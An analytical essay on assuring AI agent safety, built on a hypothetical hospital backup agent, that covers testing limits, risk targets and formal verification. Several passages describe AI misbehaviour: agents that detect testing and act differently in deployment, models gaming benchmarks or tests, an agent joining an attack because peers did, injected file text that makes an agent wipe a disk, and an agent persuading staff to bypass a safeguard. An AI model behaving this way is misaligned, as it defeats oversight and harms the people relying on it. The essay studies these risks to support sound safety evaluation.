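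Such a change can be as ordinary as a clock error. Some computers store the time as a signed 32-bit count of seconds since 1970. On 19 January 2038 this count will overflow, and the date will jump back to December 1901. Suppose the agent keeps the ten newest backups and deletes the rest. It could work perfectly for years, but after the jump every new backup would look like the oldest, and the agent would delete it at once. Testers who know about the problem can check for it by setting the clock forward, but they can't set up a test for a condition that nobody has thought of.

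### Different systems, identical test results

An agent might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers two systems that respond identically in every situation a test can produce, but differently elsewhere. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the system's responses. Since these are the same for both systems, each possible record is as likely with one system as with the other. No analysis of the records can therefore do better than guessing which system produced them, however often the tester repeats the test.

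Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that must cross a 10 × 10 grid without stepping into lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In the deployment layouts, which stand for real use, they appear only half the time. A robust agent avoids the lava in either case. A conditional agent takes the safe path when it sees enough guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. He ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting.

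| Agent | Failures in the test layouts | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Conditional | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The conditional agent did slightly better in the test, with 8 failures against 9. This requires only a cue that differs between testing and use, not an intention to deceive.

The theorem is less surprising than it may sound, because it assumes that two such systems exist. It does not establish how likely training is to produce the conditional kind. There is some evidence that test results can mislead in this way. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks after training on texts describing evaluation procedures.

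More realistic tests would help. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between testing and use by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the information that an agent's observations give it about whether it is being tested. (*I* is in nats, units of about 1.44 bits, and the formula assumes that testing and use are equally likely beforehand.) An agent that cannot detect any difference must therefore act the same way in both. But the limit is loose for rare events. It can show that the probability of a destructive command is at most one in a million higher in use than in testing only if *I* is no more than 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats, which would require an almost perfectly realistic test.

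Santos-Grueiro suggests looking at a system's internal computations as well as its behaviour, but doesn't claim that current tools are good enough for guarantees. The hospital can also choose safeguards that work for either kind of agent. If the agent has no access to a backup disk, the hospital knows that the agent's commands cannot erase that disk, whether or not the agent would behave differently outside a test.

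### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Even if a developer could show that one agent is safe, the hospital may run several. Suppose one agent frees space on the main disk, deleting a record only if it finds a copy in the archive. Another frees space in the archive, deleting a record only if it finds a copy on the main disk. Either agent alone always leaves one copy. But if both check the same record at the same time, each finds the other copy and both delete, so the record is lost even though both agents followed their rules.

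Großmann makes a general argument of this kind about alignment, which means that an AI system acts according to human intentions or values. He argues that if the alignment of individual systems is supposed to justify using them, it has to hold when they interact with other aligned systems. If developers need a separate account of what makes a group aligned, the guarantee for each system does not extend to the group. The same problem arises when the group interacts with people and institutions.

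Großmann argues this informally, citing several experiments. Shen and colleagues built organisations out of AI models that Anthropic had trained to follow its written principles, and compared them with single models. The organisations achieved their business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. In simulations by De Marzo and colleagues, each agent had a default opinion, but pressure to conform could drive the whole population to the opposite one. Großmann also quotes an agent from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which recognised that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". None of these cases shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, as he acknowledges for the experiments, so they are weaker evidence than a case in which safe parts fail together.

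The two deleting agents are such a case. Each agent was safe only if nothing else deleted the other copy, and the second agent made this assumption false. If the hospital lets only one agent at a time check and delete, the second agent will find that its copy is the last one and leave it alone. A short proof then covers both agents together. Großmann is right that safety does not carry over to the group automatically, but it can sometimes be established for the group.

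This is much harder when the surroundings include society. Großmann gives the example of predictive policing, which Ensign and colleagues analysed. A program sends more police to an area, the police observe more crime there, and the program uses these observations to send still more police. This can happen even if the observations accurately reflect the crime rate wherever the police go. The program's decisions change the data it later relies on, so a model of the city made before the program was introduced may no longer apply.

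### Does uncertain mean unsafe?

None of these arguments shows that an AI system will probably do harm. Concluding "it is unsafe" from "we cannot be certain that it is safe" requires a further premise about how much risk is acceptable. Großmann offers one reason to set that limit very low, which is that rare failures add up when people use a system on a large scale. An agent that destroys a record once in a billion tasks would do so about once in a thousand years at a hospital that gives it a million tasks a year. Across 10,000 such hospitals, it would happen about ten times a year. Large-scale use therefore lowers the acceptable probability of failure, but not to zero.

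People can also be nearly certain of an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. Anyone can expect a strong chess program to beat a novice without foreseeing its moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he confidently expects to arrive because he knows his friend is a competent driver and is trying to get there.

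Yampolskiy argues that people cannot predict what a superintelligence, an AI more intelligent than any human, will do. A person who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition. But this argument is about individual decisions, so people may still be able to predict the result, as with the chess program. Whether this is reassuring depends on the system's goal, since a very capable system would probably achieve a harmful goal too.

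Some predictions don't depend on the agent's goals. If staff keep a backup disk in a safe and never connect it to a machine the agent can reach, nobody needs to foresee the agent's commands to know that they won't erase the disk. Jilk's point about small differences growing quickly matters little here because the prediction doesn't depend on fine detail. But it does depend on the staff keeping the disk disconnected, and a capable agent might persuade a technician to connect it. The agent might also corrupt the records before anyone copies them.

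### Proving aims and proving outcomes

Yudkowsky has said that the proofs he hoped for would not establish good outcomes. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010), quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky says that such proofs would cover only what happens inside a computer's processor. They might show that an AI will try to maximise a particular goal given its beliefs, and that it will preserve this property whenever it modifies itself. *Technical definitions of FAI*, a message on the SL4 mailing list, similarly defines a friendly AI as one that provably keeps some chosen property while improving itself. The message still allows for a small probability of hardware faults, and it leaves open which property to choose.

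Goertzel calls an AI with such a proof "internally" friendly, rather than "physically" friendly. An AI could be internally friendly but not physically friendly through no fault of its own. His extreme example is an alien civilisation that destroys any planet on which a being reaches an IQ above 1000. He also points out that any proof about the physical world relies on current science. Physicists in the 1800s could have proved from the laws they accepted that nuclear weapons were impossible.

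Jilk and Yudkowsky therefore agree that a proof about an AI's reasoning is a proof about its intentions. Such a proof could still be valuable. If the hospital's agent provably tries to preserve records, they could be lost only through a mistaken belief, a fault or an outside event, and the hospital could concentrate its other safeguards on those three causes.

Yampolskiy goes further, writing that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that humans can control a highly capable AI "even in principle". He says that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that those who claim this problem is solvable bear the burden of proof. He expects that researchers can make AI safer but never completely safe, and considers this insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake.

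Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's arguments against giving up too soon. Calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it. According to Yudkowsky, an impossibility proof could show that no AI can modify itself many times while knowably keeping its decision system stable and its total probability of failure below a low limit. Alternatively, it could show that nobody can keep the probability of failure similarly low when tying an AI's decisions to the consequences its programmers intend. Proving only that the probability of failure is above zero would not be enough.

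Yampolskiy's proof also falls short of this. He imagines giving the order "Disobey!" to an AI that is supposed to follow every order literally. Obeying this order would mean disobeying, so the AI fails to follow it whatever it does. This shows that no system can follow every conceivable order, but the hospital needs an agent that won't destroy its records, and such an agent can reject a contradictory command. Yampolskiy accepts that people can verify and fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. His main claim is about a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and neither side has a proof for that case.

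His point about the burden of proof is stronger as advice about what to build. The lack of a known method does not show that none exists. But a developer who proposes to run a dangerous system should have evidence about that system, rather than just hope that someone will find a method later.

Any such evidence will depend on conditions. Großmann criticises the guaranteed safe AI that Dalrymple and colleagues propose because its guarantees hold only if the world model is accurate enough, which is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. But some conditions are much easier to support than others. Hospital staff can check every day that the backup disk is in the safe and log who opens the door. They have much less evidence that next year's tasks will resemble this year's, and behaviour in tests alone cannot show that the agent would act the same way outside them. Broader claims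 also depend on conditions that are harder to support. The hospital needs to understand the disk, the safe and the people who have keys before it can claim that the agent cannot erase the disk, but an AI's developers would need to understand society before they could claim that the AI will be good for it.

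## Setting a safety target other than zero risk

The hospital cannot rule out every loss of records, so its managers have to decide how large a chance of loss they would accept. They should set this limit before anyone tests the agent, and they should choose a number for which evidence could show that the agent's risk is too high.

### From a yearly budget to a rate per task

The managers can set a target by naming the harmful event, counting how many times a year the agent could cause it, choosing the highest yearly chance they would accept, and converting that yearly limit into a limit per action. In the hospital, the event is the permanent loss of patient records, and the agent does 1,000,000 tasks a year. Suppose the managers choose a limit of 1% a year, leaving aside for now whether the agent's benefits justify any risk.

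Let *p* be the chance that a single task destroys records. The task then does no such harm with probability 1 − *p*. If the tasks are independent, all *n* of them do no harm with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one loss is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For this to equal 0.01 when *n* is 1,000,000, *p* must be 1 − 0.99^(1/1,000,000), or about 1.005 × 10⁻⁸. The hospital's target is therefore about one in 100 million per task. Dividing the budget by the number of tasks gives almost the same answer, because the formula is very close to *np* when *np* is small. Division also keeps the total risk within the budget when the tasks are not independent, because the chance of at least one loss cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual tasks.

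The same formula shows how other rates would work out over a year:

| Chance of loss per task | Average number of losses a year | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% |

A failure rate of one in a million sounds strict, but an agent with that rate would probably lose records within its first year.

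The budget also depends on how many hospitals and years it covers. A regulator who wanted at most a 1% chance of any loss in a year across 1,000 similar hospitals would need a rate of 10⁻¹¹ per task. A hospital that keeps the agent for ten years at a 1% risk per year has a 9.6% chance of a loss over that period.

Changing the unit can make the same target look stricter or weaker. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a 1% yearly budget is about one in 900,000 per hour, which looks roughly a hundred times weaker than one in 100 million per task. The managers could also count only the tasks that could destroy records. If these are the 100 tasks a year that replace the encryption keys, each may have about a one in 10,000 chance of destroying records. This target is much easier to test, but it is valid only if the other 999,900 tasks cannot destroy records. If the hospital starts replacing its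 keys ten times as often, it also has to make each replacement ten times safer to meet the same yearly target.

### How aviation and nuclear power chose their numbers

The best-known safety target in engineering is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites US aviation guidance from 1988, under which a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have at most this probability. The target applies to each kind of failure separately, though people sometimes mistake it for the overall risk of a crash.

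According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Assuming that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions could meet the limit for each one and still have ten times the intended accident rate.

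The number is only part of the regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the 1988 guidance with a new circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which also refers to a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. The circular describes exceptions to the numerical target as well. Emergency exits and lighting, for example, matter only in an evacuation, and so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probability of each scenario. The FAA therefore requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for this equipment instead of a probability.

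Nuclear regulators in the United States started from the risks that people already face. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, set two goals for the area around a power plant:

- The risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person nearby should be at most 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in other accidents.
- The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

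If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, for example, the limit for reactor accidents is one in 2 million. Many people in the industry had argued for 1% instead of 0.1%, so the ratio was partly a matter of negotiation. The goals were not regulations, but they influenced the NRC's decisions about whether to require improvements at existing plants. The goals also cover only deaths, so an accident that killed nobody but made a city uninhabitable could satisfy both.

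The hospital could use the same method. If its records have a 5% chance each year of being lost to fire, flood or theft, a target of 0.1% of that risk would be 0.005% a year, which is 200 times stricter than the managers' 1%. Comparison with existing risks therefore does not determine the target, because someone still has to choose the ratio.

British regulators use two risk limits. Koessler and colleagues report that in the nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between these limits, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator can stop adding safeguards only when the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. This framework goes back to the Health and Safety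 at Work Act of 1974, and many industries elsewhere have adopted it.

Suppose the hospital treats 1% as its upper limit and 0.01% as broadly acceptable, and estimates the agent's yearly risk at 0.5%. The agent is below the upper limit, but the managers still have to look for improvements. If losing the records would cost £10 million, a backup disk that reduces the risk to 0.1% saves an average of £40,000 a year. The hospital has to buy the disk if it costs £5,000 a year, and probably even if it costs £60,000, because a cost somewhat above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. At £2 million it could refuse. Critics call the principle vague and say that it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation, and they could cite the £60,000 disk as an example. But with only a single limit, the hospital would have no reason to improve an agent that barely met it.

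### What is different about AI

An AI developer can use all this arithmetic, but the numbers depend on facts about aircraft and reactors that may not hold for AI.

Engineers can divide an aircraft's risk among 100 failure conditions because they know roughly what those conditions are. The hospital could try the same with its agent by identifying four ways of losing records, such as deletion, overwriting, lost encryption keys and gradual corruption, and giving each a quarter of the budget, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per task. This leaves nothing for a fifth way that nobody has listed. The difficulty is much greater for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. Koessler and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to map every path from such a model's abilities to serious harm. For those cases, the FAA's treatment of emergency exits may be a better precedent than the 10⁻⁹ figure. When nobody can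 estimate how often something will fail, a regulator can require a specific safeguard, such as a backup disk with no connection to the agent.

Attackers can also trigger failures that are rare in ordinary use. Suppose one file in 100 million happens to contain text that makes the agent wipe a disk. If the agent reads one file per task, it meets the hospital's target in ordinary use. But an attacker who discovers the text can put it in a file on purpose, and the agent will fail every time it reads that file. The rate of 10⁻⁸ covers only accidents in a normal mix of tasks, so the hospital needs a separate estimate of how likely someone is to find such a weakness and use it within the year. That estimate could rise suddenly if somebody publishes the text.

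AI systems also change faster than aircraft. Each new model needs new evidence that it meets the target, but the target can stay the same. Koessler and colleagues count this as an advantage of risk limits over detailed rules, because a limit does not commit regulators to safeguards that may soon be out of date.

The largest difference may be in how bad the worst outcome could be. An air crash can kill the people on board and some on the ground. Nobody knows of a comparable maximum for an AI that can carry out cyberattacks or help people make biological weapons. This matters for any target expressed as an average. Suppose disasters that kill 10 people happen once a year, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster five times rarer. Disasters that kill 100 people then happen once in five years, and those that kill 1,000 happen once in 25. The three sizes cause an average of 10, 20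 and 40 deaths a year, so the larger, rarer disasters add more to the average. If the pattern continues, nearly all the expected harm comes from events too rare for anyone to have observed.

Regulators in other fields often set a separate limit for each level of severity. They may draw the limits on a graph called an F/N diagram, which shows the highest acceptable frequency of accidents for each number of deaths. A developer could do the same for AI, but would still need to decide where the graph should end.

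### Limits proposed for AI

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguish three kinds of threshold that a developer or regulator could use. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale. A capability threshold is an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

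They prefer risk thresholds in principle, because a capability may be harmless if nobody can misuse it. But in 2024 they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether a company could release a model. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

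In the hospital, the managers could start from their budget of 1% a year and work out how the agent might exceed it. They might conclude that the risk would be too high if the agent could obtain an administrator's password without help, and make that ability the capability threshold. Testers can check for it directly, and if the agent has it, the hospital must disconnect its backup disk before using the agent. The managers still need a rough estimate of risk to choose the threshold, but they do not need a new estimate for every decision.

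Developers have since mostly adopted capability thresholds without publishing the risk limits behind them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out the level at which severe risks would become intolerable, which they could define by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or other means. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025 and that nine of them used capability thresholds. It quotes passages in which the nine companies explain their thresholds, and none of these gives a maximum probability of harm. Microsoft, for instance, chose qualitative thresholds because it wanted flexibility while methods of assessing risk were still developing. The policies of xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, but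 a benchmark score measures what a model does in a test and does not limit the chance of a disaster.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not set a maximum probability of harm either. Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, developers who sign the Code must define measurable tiers of systemic risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may also add risk estimates. Two companies could therefore comply with the measure while accepting very different risks.

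OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, which the company wrote to comply with the Code and a Californian law, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of several such risks, but its rules for accepting a risk set no maximum probability. The company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence and leaves a safety margin. In some cases where it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it treated the model as if it had. This is cautious, but an outsider cannot tell from it whether OpenAI would accept a yearly risk of one in a thousand or one in a million.

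There is therefore no clear example of a developer publishing a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe by late 2026, but METR's comparison is too old to rule out that one of the other companies adopted one that year.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has said that the risk of human extinction from AI should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He thought that humanity would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his testimony, which he gave in December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

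Some people inside the industry think the actual risk is far higher. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year, which is roughly a million times Russell's limit.

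Russell himself has given a larger factor. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he said that nuclear plants in Europe must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year and that AI was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". The factor would fit extinction estimates of 10% to 50% divided by his limit of one in 100 million. But such estimates usually cover many years, while his limit is for a single year. Spreading the total over several decades would reduce the factor considerably, but it would still be very large.

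A more serious difficulty is that nobody can measure the risk Russell wants to limit. When lawyers asked him whether there was a reliable way to put a percentage on it, he said this was very difficult, partly because people do not understand how AI systems work. Hubinger's 10% is also a personal judgement. Such estimates cannot show that a particular system meets Russell's limit, but they can support the claim that AI has not met it, because a developer would need strong evidence to lower the figure by a factor of a million.

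The limit would also have to cover every AI system in the world. If the 20 companies that have joined the Seoul commitments shared it equally, the combined risk from each company's models could be at most one in 2 billion a year. Companies have little reason to agree on such a division on their own. NDTV reports that Russell has called on governments to set acceptable levels for each type of consequence, and Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate authority to set risk thresholds.

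### How a target can mislead

Russell's limit and the hospital's target are both 10⁻⁸, but Russell's is a million times stricter because it covers a whole year, while the hospital's covers one task. A vendor could exploit this difference by advertising a very low failure rate per task without saying how often customers will use the system. Anyone assessing such a rate also needs the number of tasks, to multiply by the rate.

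Averages can also hide the outcomes that matter most. Suppose the hospital has 500,000 patients and compares two agents. One loses the records of about five patients every year. The other usually loses none, but each year it has a one in 100,000 chance of destroying the whole archive. Both lose an average of five patients' records a year. The hospital could recover from losing five records by examining those patients again, but it might have to close if it lost the archive. The 1% target doesn't solve this problem because it treats all permanent losses alike. Under that target, the managers would reject the agent that loses a few records every year and accept the one that might destroy the archive. They could add a much lower limit on the probability of a loss that affects more than, say, 1,000 patients.

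With about 8 billion people alive, a one in 100 million yearly chance of extinction amounts to an average of 80 deaths a year. The average doesn't reflect that everyone would die at once and that there would be no later generations, so it makes the risk sound like a minor hazard.

An average over people can also hide a risk. The NRC's goals limit the risk to an average person near the plant, so a few people could be in much more danger even when the goals are met. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

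The most tempting mistake is to choose a target that the available evidence already supports. If the hospital's tests can show only that the agent fails in fewer than one task in 100,000, the managers may decide that this rate is good enough, even though it would make a loss within the year almost certain. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁸ by testing alone would take many more tasks than the agent does in a year, so the managers will be under strong pressure to relax the target. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting limits in advance because companies have an incentive to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable.

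Fixing the target moves some of this pressure to the estimate. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, describes two nuclear plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, then revised this to only twice as likely. The later figure may well be more accurate, but such a large change shows how much the result can depend on the analysts' choices. If they look for errors only while the estimate is above the limit, they will correct the mistakes that make a system look dangerous and keep those that make it look safe. The hospital can reduce this bias by deciding in advance how it will calculate the agent's risk, and by having someone with no stake in the result check the calculation whether or not the agent passes.

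## Proving safety relative to a model

The hospital will accept at most a 1% chance per year of permanently losing records, and it needs evidence that the agent stays within this limit. A proof is attractive because it covers cases nobody has tested. But a proof applies to mathematical objects, so someone first has to describe the agent, the hospital's computers and the loss of records in mathematical terms.

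### What the certificate asserts

Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteed safe AI, in which a verifier checks the system against a specification and a world model. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the system relevant to the specification. Where the model can't be exact, it should allow everything that can really happen and more, so that a proof of safety in the model still holds in the world.

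Suppose the hospital keeps its whole archive on two disks. In the world model, each disk fails on a given night with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, the two disks fail independently, and the agent replaces a failed disk before the next night. The archive is gone only if both disks fail on the same night. The chance of this within a year is at most

365 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3.65 × 10⁻⁶,

which is far below 1%. Without the assumption of independence, the proof gives much less. The chance that both disks fail on one night still cannot exceed the chance that one of them does, so the yearly bound becomes 365 × 10⁻⁴, or about 3.7%, and the hospital misses its target. Both calculations are correct. Which of them applies depends on whether, for example, one power surge could destroy both disks.

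This upper bound on a probability is weaker than a full proof but stronger than an estimate that converges on the right value only with more computation. The hospital could get such an estimate by simulating many years in the model and counting how many end in a loss. But if the true chance is 3.65 × 10⁻⁶ a year, a simulation of 1,000 years will almost certainly contain no loss, and the estimate will be zero.

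David Dalrymple, the first author of that paper, also designed a research programme around the idea for ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The plan by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the general form of the claim that a certificate should prove:

for every *C* in *I*, P(the system does something unsafe, starting from *C*) ≤ *p*.

Here *I* is the set of conditions the system might operate under once people start using it. The claim has to hold for the worst condition in *I*, so nobody needs to know how likely each condition is. If the disks' nightly failure rate is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the proof has to work for 1 in 10,000. A safety test, by contrast, estimates how often a model misbehaves on a finite list of questions.

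The certificate depends on several assumptions. The real conditions must be in *I*, and the specification must describe the harm that people care about. The hospital must run the same system that the proof covers, on hardware that behaves as modeled. Finally, the program that checks the proof must be correct, though this is the easiest assumption to support because such a program can be small.

Whether an agent counts as safe depends on how the specification is worded. Dalrymple's sample specification requires a probability below 10⁻⁴ that someone suffers harm they would have avoided, in the same circumstances, if the AI had done nothing. For the hospital, the harm would be the loss of a record. If a disk failure would have destroyed the record anyway, the loss does not count against the agent, which seems fair. But an agent that never makes its required backups would also pass, because doing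 nothing would have had the same result. The specification also sets no time period, and its limit is the same for one victim as for a million.

### Finding a proof and checking it

Dalrymple planned to use AI for most of the work. AI systems of roughly human ability would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. Another AI, possibly much more capable, would then search for a proof. It would not have to be trustworthy, because a simple, formally verified program would check its proof. Developers would also train the deployed system to make its behaviour easier to prove things about. Dalrymple calls this arrangement a gatekeeper.

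It works only if checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Suppose that the number of intact copies of the archive goes up by one each night with probability 0.9 and down by one with probability 0.1. Give each state with *k* copies the score (1/9)ᵏ, so that the score is 1 when no copy is left. The average score after one more night is

0.9 × (1/9)ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.1 × (1/9)ᵏ⁻¹ = (1/9)ᵏ,

which equals the current score. Since the average never rises, the chance of ever reaching a score of 1 cannot exceed the starting score. If the hospital starts with three copies, this is 1/729, or about 0.14%, for all future time. Someone had to think of the score, but anyone can check it with a line of algebra. Mathematicians call a quantity whose average never rises a supermartingale, and Dalrymple includes certificates of this type among those that the programme could use.

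The model in this example has room for unlimited copies. If the hospital has room for only ten, the same nightly chances make an eventual total loss certain, though it would probably take millions of years. The proof for unlimited copies is still valid, and a checker would accept it because it only compares the proof with the model.

### A network that can be verified by hand

Suppose the agent uses a small neural network to compare two backup copies. The inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the sizes of the copies divided by their usual size, and both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The output is

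*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁),

where ReLU(*z*) is again *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The agent raises an alarm if *y* is above 0.3, and the hospital wants a proof that sizes in this normal range never set off the alarm.

At least one of the two units is always 0, so *y* is the difference between the sizes. This difference is at most 0.2, when one copy is at 1.1 and the other at 0.9, so the claim that *y* ≤ 0.3 is true.

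The simplest verification method, interval arithmetic, cannot prove it. This method works out a range for each quantity in turn. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first unit lies between 0 and 0.2, and so does the second. Adding the two upper limits gives *y* ≤ 0.4. This bound is correct but too loose, because the method treats the units as if both could reach 0.2 at once. A verifier that used only intervals would be sound, because its upper limits are never too low, but incomplete, because it would fail to approve a network that meets the specification.

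Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the second unit is 0 and the first is at most 0.2, so *y* ≤ 0.2. If *x*₁ is smaller, the first unit is 0 and the second is at most 0.2, so the same limit holds. The two cases cover every input, so the verifier can approve the network.

In a larger network, every unit that might be either positive or zero can double the number of cases, so thirty such units can produce about a billion. Verifiers avoid much of this work by splitting only where the limit is still too loose and by stopping work on a case once they have proved it, a strategy called branch and bound. They could also split the inputs instead of the units. Halving both input ranges gives four smaller squares, and interval arithmetic proves *y* ≤ 0.2 on each. But an image with 784 pixels has 784 inputs, and halving every range would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

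A better bound can sometimes make splitting unnecessary. When *z* is between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(*z*) is never above the straight line 0.5*z* + 0.1, which joins the two ends of its graph. Using this line for both units gives

*y* ≤ 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + 0.1 = 0.2.

The inputs cancel because the line, unlike an interval, keeps some of the relationship between each unit and the inputs. In deep networks, the small gaps between lines and units add up from layer to layer, so verifiers often need both lines and splitting.

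The claim that *y* ≤ 0.2 is true in ordinary mathematics, but a computer using standard double-precision numbers calculates 1.1 − 0.9 as about 0.20000000000000007. A proof that ignores rounding would be wrong about the program that runs. The claim that *y* ≤ 0.3 leaves enough margin for the rounding error not to matter.

### How far verifiers reach

*Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) cited VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, as evidence that formal methods were already becoming applicable to some networks with more than 100 million parameters. But the number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. If *x*₁ in the small network is always between 1.0 and 1.1 and *x*₂ between 0.9 and 1.0, the sign of their difference is fixed, and interval arithmetic alone gives the exact answer. A verifier may therefore succeed on a large network with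 a narrow set of inputs and fail on a much smaller one with a wide set.

A typical property for such tools is adversarial robustness, for example that slightly changing an image's pixels never changes the label a network gives it. This property concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. Dalrymple points out that physical safety also requires a model of how the outputs affect the world.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular Python testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that useful proofs about language models are out of reach. Even a very small model has a few billion parameters, which he considers far too many for formal verification tools. He adds that a verifier's conclusions are irrelevant if it treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. The small network shows that rounding need not invalidate a proof if the claim holds by a comfortable margin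 and the verifier accounts for the largest possible rounding error. But rounding is a real problem for a huge network, where errors can build up over many layers.

Some properties are easy to prove for a network of any size. If the last step of a program replaces every output above 0.3 with 0.3, a one-line proof shows that the output never exceeds 0.3, whatever the network does. In the hospital this would be a bad idea, because it would meet the specification by disabling the alarm. A cap is useful when the output is something worth limiting, such as the number of files the agent may delete in one task.

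For networks that control physical equipment, researchers are trying to train a second network to supply a certificate, like the score in the example with copies of the archive. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of ARIA's plan, calls this promising because it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. Dalrymple himself wrote in 2023 that verifying a fully general AI may be impossible. He proposed using general AI to develop solutions to particular tasks and certifying those solutions instead.

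### Proofs written by AI

Ordinary software is much better suited to proof than a frontier model. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It used formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. But as systems grew, proving things about them took too much work. Ammann and the companies in Metz's report expect AI to change this.

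AI also makes proofs more necessary, because it produces code faster than people can review it. Ammann writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. In her more modest example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

Proofs may also be better than tests for training AI to program. A model can pass tests by handling only the tested cases, but a proof has to cover every case. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that this makes a proof checker much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests.

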